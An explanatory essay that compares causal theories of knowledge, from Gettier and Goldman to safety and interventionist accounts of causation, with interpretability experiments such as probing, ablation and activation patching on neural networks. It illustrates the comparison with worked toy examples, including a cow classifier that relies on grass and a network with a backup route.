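# Causal theories of knowledge and experiments on the internals of neural networks

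## Lucky true answers and the parts of a neural network that can be tested

A causal theory of knowledge holds that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the right causal connection links it to the fact that makes it true. Philosophers began to propose such theories in the late 1960s to explain why people who are right by accident do not know. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have since developed experiments that bear on this idea, in which they run a network on a question, change one of its internal quantities partway through and check whether the answer changes. A philosopher can stipulate why the person in an invented example believes something, whereas the reason for a network's answer can, at least in principle, be investigated by experiment. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a network's correct answers ever meet the conditions that causal theories set.

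### Why a true belief can fall short of knowledge

Dylan, a card player in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, comes to believe that the top card of a freshly shuffled deck is the jack of hearts, because he is fond of jacks. The dealer turns the card over and Dylan is right. The chance of that was 1 in 32, and nobody would say that he knew. For a long time the usual remedy was to ask for good evidence as well. On this account a person knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, the person believes P, and the person is justified in believing P. Knowledge is justified true belief. (The formula often goes by the name of the traditional analysis, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), it was mainly its twentieth-century critics who spelled it out.)

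Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) shows that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, since good evidence sometimes misleads. He also assumes that if someone justifiably believes P, sees that P entails Q and accepts Q for that reason, then the belief in Q is justified too.

In Gettier's story, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has always had a Ford for as long as Smith can remember, and he has just offered Smith a lift while driving one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks three place names at random, Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk, and for each one forms the statement that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in that place. An either/or statement is true as long as one half of it is true, so all three follow from Jones's owning a Ford.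 Smith sees this and accepts all three. But Jones doesn't own a Ford. He is driving a rented car, and by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. The Barcelona statement is therefore true, and Smith is justified in believing it, but hardly any philosopher who has considered the case thinks he knows it.

Brown's being in Barcelona is the statement's truth-maker, the fact that makes it true. But Smith came to believe the statement because of a car, and Brown's being in Barcelona played no part. If Brown had been in Lisbon that day, Smith would have held the same belief on the same grounds and been wrong. Philosophers now call any justified belief that is true only by accident in this way a Gettier case, although such cases are much older than Gettier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and then, on reaching the spot, finds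 real water under a rock.

An anti-luck condition is a requirement, added to true belief, that keeps accidentally true beliefs from counting as knowledge. Justification was supposed to do this but only partly succeeded. An early repair added that the belief must not rest on an inference from anything false. This handles the case of Smith, who reasoned from a false belief about a Ford, but it fails in other cases. Suppose James sees a robot dog in a field that looks exactly like a real one and believes that a dog is there, while a real dog lies hidden a few feet away. James seems to have inferred nothing from a falsehood, because he simply looked, but his belief is still true only by luck.

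In 1968 Peter Unger made it part of the definition of knowledge that the belief must not be true merely by luck. Some luck is harmless, though, and it is hard to say which kind matters. Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it was lucky to win, but still learns things from it. A language model that happened to train on accurate books is lucky in the same harmless way. The damaging kind is luck in how a particular belief comes to match a particular fact. In 1967 Alvin Goldman had tried to specify what is missing in such cases by proposing that the fact must be causally connected to the belief in a suitable way.

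### The same question about a machine

Software can apparently be right by luck, much as Smith was. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a system that recommended vectorizing a program called jacobi-2d, which means rewriting it so that the processor handles several numbers at once. The change was supposed to reduce cache misses, the delays that occur when data has not yet reached the processor's fast memory. The program did run faster, but for a different reason. The paper treats the case as epistemic luck and compares it to Gettier's.

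The comparison is apt, but it relies on the system's explanation, which is another output and may not describe how the system reached its recommendation. A chess player can find a good move by sound judgement and then explain it badly. Likewise, the system may have computed something relevant to the program's speed and added a stock explanation afterwards. A model could also give a flawless explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. Finding out what the recommendation was based on would require examining the computation behind it.

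Can a researcher examine the internals of a model that answers correctly and tell whether it was right for the right reason? Asking this assumes that models have beliefs, but only in the sense that a model's "belief" is whatever internal state determines its answer.

### What there is to open

Nearly all modern language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière 2024) describes how the most common kind learns. The model receives some text and predicts the next word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all its calculations, so that the same context would produce a smaller error next time. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers each part of the network computes while processing an input,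 differ from one input to the next.

Text enters the network as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cuts "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".) The network turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and this vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, think of the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so that after n layers the stream at a given position is a plain sum:

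xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here x₀ is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the contributions of the two kinds of component in each layer. The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head gives a weight to the current token and to each one before it, and copies information in proportion to those weights. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of 96 layers, 9,216 in all. The m terms come from multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the information at one token without looking at the others. Since the stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove one term or replace it with another, then see how the later layers process the changed sum.

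After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers often measure the logit difference, which is the score for one answer minus the score for another. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of zero means that the model gives both answers the same probability.

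Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the network predicts the next word at the last token, "in", which doesn't by itself indicate the city. Whatever the network has stored about the tower has to reach that position from the tokens that name it, and only attention heads can carry it there.

### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. To build one for grammatical number, for example, a researcher collects sentences whose subjects are labeled singular or plural, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the label from those activations. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the property can be recovered from the activations at that layer.

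An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the property. Millière lists two ways its accuracy can mislead. First, the probe may have learned the property itself, since a flexible classifier can memorise patterns in its training data. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well on these, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence that the activations encode the property. Second, the activations may contain the information without it affecting the output. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested for this by erasing properties such as part of speech from a model's activations, and found that a property a probe detects easily may matter little to the model's predictions. A better probe cannot solve this second problem, because probing only measures activations and does not change them.

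It does help to intervene, which means setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and letting everything after it run as usual. In a 2018 experiment that Millière recounts, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe for grammatical number on an older type of language model. They then took sentences on which the model chose the wrong verb form and nudged the activations until the probe's reading moved towards the correct number. The model's accuracy went up, so in that case the choice of verb depended on the activations that the probe read.

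Ablation, the crudest intervention, removes a component's contribution to test how well the network performs without it. The result can depend on what replaces that contribution, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, distinguishes several options: zero, the component's average value, a random value, or the component's value on another input.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that it and closely related methods go by various names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with three runs. In the first, the network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the experimenter saves the activations. In the second, it processes "The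 Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token, with the saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change in this setting, and the size of the move measures its indirect effect. The experimenter then repeats the third run for other layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

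A patch can only show the effect of differences between the two prompts the experimenter chose. Both prompts here ask for the location of a landmark, so an activation that encodes "the answer is a place" will be much the same in both runs, and swapping it will have little or no effect, even if the network needs it to answer correctly.

### A cow on grass

An invented classifier, small enough to work by hand, shows how these tools come apart. It looks at photographs and has two internal quantities. S is 1 if the picture contains a cow shape and 0 if it does not; G is 1 if the picture contains grass and 0 if it does not. The classifier computes

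score = 1·S + 4·G − 2

and answers "cow" if the score is above 0. A photograph of a cow on grass scores 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, so the answer is "cow", which is correct.

If we patch G to 0, the value it would have for a cow on a beach, the score falls to −1 and the answer changes to "not a cow", though the cow shape is still there. If we restore G and patch S to 0, the value from an empty meadow, the score is 2 and the answer is still "cow". So the correct answer depended on the grass and not on the cow.

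| Picture | S | G | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 3 | cow (right) |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | 0 | −1 | not a cow (wrong) |
| Empty meadow | 0 | 1 | 2 | cow (wrong) |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | −2 | not a cow (right) |

If 95 in 100 cow photographs show grass, and 95 in 100 photographs without cows do not, this classifier is right 95% of the time, so an accuracy test on such photographs would not expose its flaw. A probe wouldn't either, since it could read cow shape from S with 100% accuracy even though S never changes the answer. S does change the score, by 1 where grass changes it by 4, so an experimenter who looked only at scores might report that the cow makes a modest contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda devote part of their advice to this choice of measure. To explain why the answer was right, the measure has to show whether the answer changes.

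Ablation can go wrong here too. Setting G to zero shows that the grass is decisive. But if G is set to its average over a collection in which nine pictures in ten show grass, the score for the cow on grass is 1 + 3.6 − 2 = 2.6, so the answer stays "cow" and the grass appears to have no effect. The same happens with any collection in which more than a quarter of the pictures show grass.

Grass is a proxy, a feature that usually accompanies the one that makes the answer true. In that respect the classifier is in a better position than Smith, because cows tend to stand on grass, whereas owning a Ford has nothing to do with being in Barcelona. But the cow makes the answer true, and the classifier would have given the same answer if the cow had been removed from this photograph.

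A transformer is harder to test than the example in two ways. First, S and G come with labels, but a transformer's activations don't, so an experimenter has to find the ones, if any, that carry cow shape or the location of the Eiffel Tower before testing them. Second, every patched run in the example matches a picture that somebody could take, such as a cow on a beach or an empty meadow, but overwriting one of a transformer's many thousands of activations can put it into a state that no input would produce. Its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to what it does with ordinary text.

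## Goldman's causal theory of knowledge and what it would ask of a model

An experiment on a network's internals can show what a correct answer depended on, but we need a theory of knowledge to judge whether it depended on the right thing. Goldman (1967) proposed the best-known causal theory in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*. He points out that if Smith had read a letter that Brown posted in Barcelona, we might well say that Smith knew, because Brown's being there would have helped cause Smith's belief. Goldman requires a causal connection only for knowledge of empirical facts and leaves mathematics to the older analysis.

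### Perception, memory and inference

A fact can cause a belief by odd routes, so most of Goldman's paper concerns which routes give knowledge. Perception is one that does. Suppose a woman looks towards a vase, but a hologram of a different vase hides it. She correctly believes that there is a vase in front of her, but she doesn't see it, because the real vase played no part in causing her belief. Goldman leaves it to the sciences to describe the process that takes place when someone does see a vase. He identifies that process as whatever happens in standard cases of seeing.

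He treats memory in the same way. To remember a fact, a person must have believed it earlier, and the earlier belief must cause the present one in the way it does in clear cases of remembering. If the person had forgotten the fact and a scientist artificially stimulated a feeling of remembering it, that would not be memory.

Inference takes more work. A traveller notices solidified lava around the countryside and, from what he believes about volcanoes, concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava has lain there since the eruption, he knows that the mountain erupted. Now suppose that it did erupt but somebody then removed all the lava, and that a century later another man, who had never heard of the eruption, put lava around to make it look as if there had been one. The traveller sees the same landscape, reasons in the same way and reaches the same true conclusion, but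 this time he doesn't know it. If B(x) stands for "he believes x", the good case looks like this:

eruption → lava → B(lava) ⇢ B(eruption)

The solid arrows show causes, and the dotted arrow shows an inference, which also draws on his background beliefs about how lava forms. In the bad case, the first arrow is missing.

Knowledge by inference requires more than an unbroken causal chain. In one of Goldman's cases, a reader overlooks a misprint and so ends up with the truth by mistake. The knower must also reconstruct the chain correctly, with inferences that retrace the steps by which the fact led to the evidence. He may miss details as long as he gets the important links right, though Goldman admits that it is hard to say in general which links are important. Each inference must also be warranted, meaning that the beliefs it starts from strongly support the conclusion.

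On Goldman's final analysis, a person knows p exactly when the fact p has an "appropriate" causal connection with the person's belief in p. Perception, memory, correctly reconstructed causal chains and combinations of these are appropriate, and he leaves the list open. He does not require knowers to be able to state their grounds, since people know many things, such as Lincoln's year of birth, without remembering where they learned them. A model would therefore not have to explain an answer correctly, or at all, to know it. Goldman also distinguishes what knowledge is from how to find out that someone has it, and says that finding out may be difficult or even impossible.

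### A proxy that shares a cause with the truth

The fact need not cause the belief. On Sunday a man says that he intends to go downtown the next day, his friend believes him, and on Monday he goes. Monday's trip can't have caused Sunday's belief, but the man's intention caused both. Goldman calls cases in which the fact causes the belief Pattern 1, and cases in which the two have a common cause Pattern 2:

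Pattern 1: p → … → B(p)

Pattern 2: p ← common cause → … → B(p)

The common cause must produce both the belief and the fact believed. If the man changes his mind and a kidnapper then forces him to go downtown on Monday, his friend's belief that he would go was true but was not knowledge.

Pattern 2 lets us know a good deal about the future, and about things that we never saw, but it also lets in proxies. Suppose that somebody asks a language model where a certain Giulia Rossi was born, and that it answers "Italy" with nothing to go on but the name. The answer is correct. Her parents lived in Italy, which is why she was born there and why she has an Italian name, and the name produced the answer:

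birth in Italy ← parents living in Italy → name → answer "Italy"

This case has a common cause, and every causal link is intact. But the model would have given the same answer about a Giulia Rossi from Buenos Aires, and hardly anyone would say that it knew. Requiring only a causal connection does not exclude the case, so Goldman has to exclude it by requiring that the connection be "appropriate".

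It can't do so simply by banning indirect evidence. Goldman knows that smoke came out of his chimney last night because he remembers a fire in the fireplace, and the fire is separate from the smoke, just as a person's name is separate from their birth. One difference between Goldman and the model is that he has a true belief about how the fire led to the smoke. The model may have no internal state that represents where the person's parents lived, in which case it has not reconstructed the causal chain. Even if it has such a state, its inference would not be warranted, because many people with Italian names were born outside Italy, whereas a fire in a fireplace almost always makes smoke.

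*An Application in Epistemology* (2021), a seminar handout on the theory, raises a more extreme version of the problem. The Big Bang is presumably a common cause of almost every fact and belief, so Pattern 2 might seem to count nearly all true beliefs as knowledge. The handout's reply is that most people have not reconstructed even a tiny fraction of the links from the Big Bang to what they believe. I think the reply works, but it means that reconstruction, rather than causation, separates knowledge from lucky true belief.

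For a network, that would mean finding internal states that represent the links in the causal chain and help produce the answer, which is much harder than showing that changing the input changes the answer.

Goldman requires the knower to reconstruct the causal chain only where there is inference. Perception and memory need only be processes of the right kind. An experiment on a model would therefore have to show different things depending on whether we liken the model's answer to seeing or to inferring. The line between the two is unclear even for people, and Goldman declines to settle whether someone can simply see that a painting is a Picasso. He picks out the right kind of process by pointing to standard cases, and it is unclear how to do this for models, since there are no agreed examples of a model seeing or remembering.

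### Why Goldman gave up the causal connection

Nine years later Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, dropped the requirement. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming the things they pass. He gets a good view of a barn and says that it is a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, though the one he is looking at happens to be real. Goldman expects most of us, once we hear about the fakes, to withdraw the claim that Henry knows. Yet the barn caused Henry's belief through ordinary perception, so the 1967 theory counts it as knowledge.

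Goldman's new proposal is that a person knows p only if he can distinguish the actual situation from any relevant alternative in which p is false. Because of the fakes, the possibility that Henry is seeing a facsimile is a relevant alternative, and he can't rule it out. Goldman does not settle what makes an alternative relevant. For example, he leaves open whether the possibility of a facsimile would still matter if the only ones were in Sweden.

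A person can know something even if he would make a mistake in another case. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. He would also mistake a wolf for a dog, but he can still know that the dachshund is one. He believes it is a dog because of its long body, small size and droopy ears, and a wolf has none of these. An alternative situation keeps a belief from being knowledge only if it would produce the same belief through an experience that matches the actual one in every respect causally relevant to the belief. By this standard, the empty meadow does disqualify the cow classifier's answer about the cow on grass, because the two pictures differ in cow shape, which did not affect the answer. A test-set score only measures how many errors there are, whereas applying this condition requires knowing whether an error and a correct answer came about in the same way.

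The 1976 theory still requires that the object cause the experience and that the experience cause the belief. It no longer requires the fact believed, such as the animal's being a dog, to be a cause. Goldman explains in a footnote that the molecules on the animal's surface reflect the light, and something could have that surface on one side without being a dog. He also adds a condition on how the person came to form such beliefs. Sam can't tell Judy from her twin Trudy until a blow to the head makes him look for a mole over the left eye, on the same day that Judy happens to develop one. From then on he identifies her correctly, but Goldman doubts that he knows who she is. He therefore requires that the disposition to form such beliefs have an "appropriate genesis", and concedes that this is very vague. For a network, the corresponding question is how training gave the weights their values.

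Stalkfleet's *Gettiering Goldman* (2011) gives a counterexample to the 1967 theory that does not involve fake barns. Jack emails Renee on Saturday that he will be downtown on Sunday. Terrorists who plan to kidnap the President there intercept the email. Jack is a trained government operative, and they fear he will interfere, so they seize him and take him to their base, which is also downtown. Renee's belief that Jack is downtown is true, and the email caused both her belief and his being there, as in Pattern 2, but she does not know that he is there.

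Goldman could answer that Renee has not reconstructed the chain, since she doesn't know about the kidnapping. But Stalkfleet then changes the story so that Jack escapes and has the lunch he had planned. Renee now seems to have known, though she was just as wrong about how he would get there. Whether the kidnapping is an important link apparently depends on how the story ends, and Goldman has no rule for deciding which links are important.

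Stalkfleet's other case is a prediction that makes itself true. Gene, a respected analyst, forecasts that a share price will rise by $100, and the forecast sets off the buying that raises it. Stalkfleet suggests requiring that the connection between fact and belief would have existed even if nobody had asserted the belief or acted on it. He says the drawback is that we would have to work out what would have happened in a situation that never arose. This matters less for a model, because an experimenter can often rerun the network with one thing changed.

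General facts, such as that all men are mortal, are a further problem because they don't seem to cause anything. Goldman's solution was that if x is logically related to y, and y causes z, then x causes z. The seminar handout gives a counterexample. Suppose I dropped the chalk and this caused it to break. "I dropped the chalk and there are infinitely many primes" entails that I dropped the chalk, so on Goldman's principle the whole conjunction caused the breakage, although the primes had nothing to do with it. The handout replaces logical relations with grounding, the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it holds.

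Sullivan (1994), in *Goldman's early causal theory of knowledge*, argued that the 1967 theory can escape many of the published objections, including Goldman's own. Still, according to the handout, almost no epistemologists now defend causal theories, although people who argue about whether we could know mathematical or moral facts still rely on them.

### Sensitivity, safety and causal safety

Several of the rival conditions concern what would have happened if things had been different. They use the symbol □→, where "A □→ C" means that if A were the case, C would be the case. Roughly, this is true if C holds in the situations where A holds that are most like the actual one.

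Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from his book of 1981, adds two such conditions to true belief:

Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p)

Adherence: p □→ B(p)

Nozick considers a causal condition on knowledge and rejects it, partly because of a case in which scientists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank until he believes that he is floating in a tank. The fact that he is in the tank is part of the cause of his belief, but he doesn't know that he is there. Nozick instead requires that the person would not believe p if p were false (sensitivity) and would believe it if p were true (adherence). The man's belief is sensitive, since he would not have it outside the tank. It fails adherence, because the scientists could just as easily have left him in the tank and given him some other belief.

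Whether sensitivity excludes a proxy depends on how we imagine the fact being false. If Giulia Rossi's mother had given birth on a trip abroad, the name would have been the same and the model would still have answered "Italy", so its answer is not sensitive. But if her parents had emigrated years earlier and given her a local name, the answer might have changed too. Barrington shows in *Where Tracking Loses Traction* that Nozick needs this second way of imagining the fact false. Someone sees lightning and believes that thunder is coming. If we imagine the lightning without the thunder, the belief stays, and we would have to deny that the person knew. To avoid this, we must suppose that the lightning never struck. Barrington calls this a backtracking counterfactual, because it changes an earlier cause to change its effect. An experimenter who sets a variable inside a network leaves the earlier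 causes alone, so the experiment does not backtrack.

Safety runs in the opposite direction:

Safety: B(p) □→ p

Safety requires that if the person were to hold the belief, it would be true. Sensitivity requires that if the belief were false, the person would not hold it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses an example from David Lewis to show why these conditions differ. It may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too. Ernest Sosa's and Timothy Williamson's versions of safety allow no false belief in any close situation, while Duncan Pritchard's tolerates a few in situations that are close but not very close.

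Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, argues that the closeness of possible situations is the wrong thing to measure. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, someone mistakes a rock for a sheep and believes there is a sheep in the field, while a real sheep is elsewhere in the field. Safety seems to handle this Gettier case, since the sheep could easily have been outside the field. But if the surrounding land could not support a sheep, the sheep would be in the field in every close situation. The belief would then be safe, but it still would not be knowledge, because it came from seeing a rock.

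Vandenburgh's condition uses a causal model. S is 1 if there is a sheep and 0 if there is not, and A is 1 if there appears to be a sheep. Two error terms cover what can go wrong. U is 1 if something other than a sheep, such as a rock, produces the appearance, and U′ is 1 if something prevents a sheep from being seen. The structural equation, which gives the value of A from the others, is

A = (S and not U′) or U

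A combination of values for S, U and U′ is relevant if each error term has either its actual value or a value that is likely given the evidence. The belief is causally safe if there is a sheep in every relevant combination in which there appears to be one. In the ordinary case both errors are absent and unlikely, so U and U′ are 0 in every relevant combination. The equation then reduces to A = S, so there is a sheep whenever there appears to be one. With the rock, U is actually 1, so A is 1 whether or not there is a sheep, and the belief is not causally safe.

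| Situation | S | U | U′ | A | Causally safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in plain view | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Rock in view, sheep hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, because U is 1 |
| Sheep in plain view, many dummy sheep nearby | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No, if U is likely |

The last row repeats the case of Henry's barn, with sheep in place of barns. The verdict depends on whether we estimate the chance of a dummy from the district or from the whole world, and Vandenburgh prefers the district. He also cites experimental evidence that many people credit Henry with knowledge, so the case that moved Goldman to abandon his theory may be weaker evidence against it than it seemed.

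The cow classifier fits the same equation. It answers "cow" exactly when there is grass, so if A is its answer and S is the cow, then U is grass and U′ is the absence of grass. With G for grass, this gives A = (S and G) or G, which is just G. Because U is 1 for the photograph of a cow on grass, the empty meadow is a relevant combination in which the answer is "cow" and there is no cow, so the correct answer was not causally safe. A model for which cow shape alone was enough to produce the answer "cow" could pass, even if grass was also enough, because on Vandenburgh's account an error on one route does no harm when another route from fact to evidence is sound.

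### Two chains from a fact to a model's answer

For some questions the truth-maker shows in the input. The cow is in the photograph, so the chain from the fact to the answer is

fact → input → internal state → answer

For others it does not. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" names the tower and doesn't say where it is. If the fact has any influence on the answer, it must be through the text on which the model was trained:

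fact → text → weights → internal state → answer

Here the prompt still affects the internal state, but only by selecting which fact is in question. In Goldman's terms, the first chain resembles perception, and the second resembles testimony preserved in memory.

An experimenter who overwrites an activation tests the link from internal state to answer. Swapping one photograph or prompt for another also tests the link from input to internal state. Neither experiment tests the earlier links in the causal chain. Suppose two models have exactly the same weights, but one learned where a building stands from people who had been there, and the other from a writer who made the location up and happened to be right. Given the same prompt, they compute the same activations, and every patch or ablation has the same effect on both, so no experiment on activations could tell them apart. On Goldman's theory,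 the first may know where the building stands, while the second does not, just as the traveller who sees the planted lava does not know about the eruption.

The first chain has the same gap. If a camera photographs a hologram of a cow while a real cow stands hidden behind it, the classifier receives pixels that a real cow might have produced. This gap is usually easy to check for, because someone can find out how the photograph was made. Tracing an answer back through billions of words of training text is much harder.

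Experiments on activations can therefore do more to refute a claim to knowledge than to establish one. If an answer depends on grass or on a surname, the causal chain fails inside the network, even if its earlier links are sound. When the answer depends on the right feature, the links outside the network still need to be checked.

### Definitions of knowledge for language models

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translate five philosophical accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models. They say that a model believes p if it assigns high confidence to p relative to the alternatives. In all but one of the definitions, a model knows p if and only if p is true, the model believes it, and a further condition holds:

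- True belief: the model also believes whatever follows from p, and nothing that contradicts it.
- Justification: the model, or its inference to p, is partially interpretable.
- Virtue: the model's cause for believing p is "motivated only by truthfulness".
- Prediction: the model probably has true beliefs about the relevant consequences of p as well.

The exception treats knowledge as basic, so that a model knows p if p is in its "knowledge bank".

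None of these definitions includes a causal condition in Goldman's sense. Only the virtue definition mentions a cause, but that cause is the model's aim in believing p, and p itself need not have had any influence. A model that learned a fabricated claim could meet this definition if the claim happened to be true and truthfulness alone caused the model to believe it.

The tests that Fierro and colleagues propose come closer to a causal condition than the definitions do. For justification, they suggest tracing the belief to training data that states p unambiguously or to reasoning that derives p. For virtue, they suggest showing that the model can tell reliable training data from unreliable data or, when the answer comes from the prompt, using interpretability methods to check that the model used it. These tests concern the links from text to answer.

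In an example from Fierro and colleagues, whether a model knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition of knowledge. They asked Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it said yes. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model fails the true-belief definition but meets the prediction definition. They also conclude that it meets the justification definition, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked. This last conclusion is doubtful because the explanation, like the one for jacobi-2d, is a separate output.

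Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and about a third computer scientists. Most people in both groups agreed with the virtue definition (62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists). When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. The survey did not offer a causal definition, which would require a model's belief in p to trace back through the training text to p itself. Someone would have to find a document that states p and also show that its author wrote it because p was true.

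## Two meanings of "cause" and which one an intervention measures

Goldman's theory requires a causal connection between a fact and a belief. Researchers who patch and ablate networks also call their methods causal, but they may mean something different by the word. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations. An event depends on a separate event if the first would not have happened without the second. An event produces another if it helps bring the other about, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. The two relations usually occur together, so we rarely have to say which one we mean.

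### Rocks, bombers and an alarm clock

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives a split second before Billy's and shatters the bottle. Her throw clearly caused the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. This is preemption, in which one cause prevents another from producing the same effect.

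Suzy's throw can cause the bottle to shatter without making any difference even to when or how it shatters. Hall shows this with an example from Steve Yablo. Billy now throws a rock with sensors and an engine, programmed to make sure that the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw is perfect, so her rock breaks the bottle and Billy's never has to act. The example answers the objection that, without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle slightly later, which would have been a different event.

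Philosophers who define causation as dependence have tried to repair the definition by adding principles, and Hall thinks that the best repairs rely on these:

- Transitivity: if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e.
- Locality: a series of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, whatever else is going on around it.

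Intrinsicness, for example, lets us count Suzy's throw as a cause because the same throw would obviously have been a cause if Billy had stayed home.

Dependence breaks all three principles. Suppose Suzy is now flying a bomber, and Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down, so she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot because the shot prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. Hall calls this double prevention. Locality fails because no chain of events runs from the shot to Suzy's plane. Intrinsicness fails because the bombing depends on the shot only if the enemy's base was going to order an attack on her. If the base had planned to call the fighter home, the same shot would have made no difference. Transitivity fails too. The enemy pilot was in the air only because his alarm clock woke him, so the shot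 depended on the alarm and the bombing depended on the shot. Transitivity would therefore make the alarm a cause of the bombing, which is absurd.

Hall concludes that the principles hold for production but not for dependence. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, but the shot did not help to produce it.

Hall also offers a definition of production, which he calls speculative. He considers a moment before the effect and looks for the smallest groups of events at that moment that would have led to the effect even if nothing else had happened then. If there is only one such group, its members are, roughly, the producers. If there are several, he looks for the same process in simpler surroundings, such as Suzy's throw without Billy's. In the cow classifier, grass was enough for the answer "cow" and cow shape was not, so the smallest group contains only the grass. By this definition, the cow shape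 did not help to produce the answer, although it added 1 to the score.

McDonnell's *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* draws a different distinction that fits this detail. Something contributes to an outcome if it affects it in any way, and makes a difference if it settles a particular contrast that interests us, such as whether a prisoner lives or dies. If all eight members of a firing squad fire fatal shots, each contributes to the prisoner's death, but none makes the difference. Similarly, the cow shape contributed to the score but did not make the difference between "cow" and "not a cow".

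### A network with a backup

Imagine a network that can complete the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" by two routes, A and B. T is 1 if the prompt names the Eiffel Tower and 0 if it names the Colosseum. The score is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", so the network answers "Paris" when it is positive:

A = 3·T

B = max(0, 3·T − A)

score = A + B − 1

The −1 represents the contribution of the rest of the network, which slightly favours "Rome". B makes up for any shortfall in A's contribution, so B contributes nothing when A contributes its full amount.

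| Run on the Eiffel Tower prompt | A | B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 3 | 0 | 2 | Paris |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Paris |
| B set to 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Paris |
| A set to 0, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Rome |

In the unchanged run, A alone raises the score for "Paris", yet ablating A doesn't change that score. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither route matters.

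Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers have already found backups of this kind in language models. Mueller thinks simple ablation would still discover A and miss only B, but that is true only when the backup is incomplete. If B could reach no more than 2, ablating A would lower the score from 2 to 1. The researcher would then notice A but credit it with only a third of what it wrote.

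The last row of the table shows how to recover A's role. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) describes a murder with the same structure. An assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a backup would have poisoned it if the assassin had not, so the victim would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the backup did nothing, the victim would have survived without the assassin's poison. Similarly, if we hold B at 0, the network's answer depends on A.

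Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, built a general definition of actual causation on this idea. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and changing the event changes the outcome while we hold some other variables fixed. They add conditions on which variables we may hold fixed and at what values. James Woodward's interventionist account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is similar. A variable is a direct cause of another if some intervention on it would change the other while every remaining variable in the model stays fixed at some value. Woodward requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through its target. An experimenter who overwrites a single number in a network can be sure of this, but doctors seldom can, because drugs have side effects.

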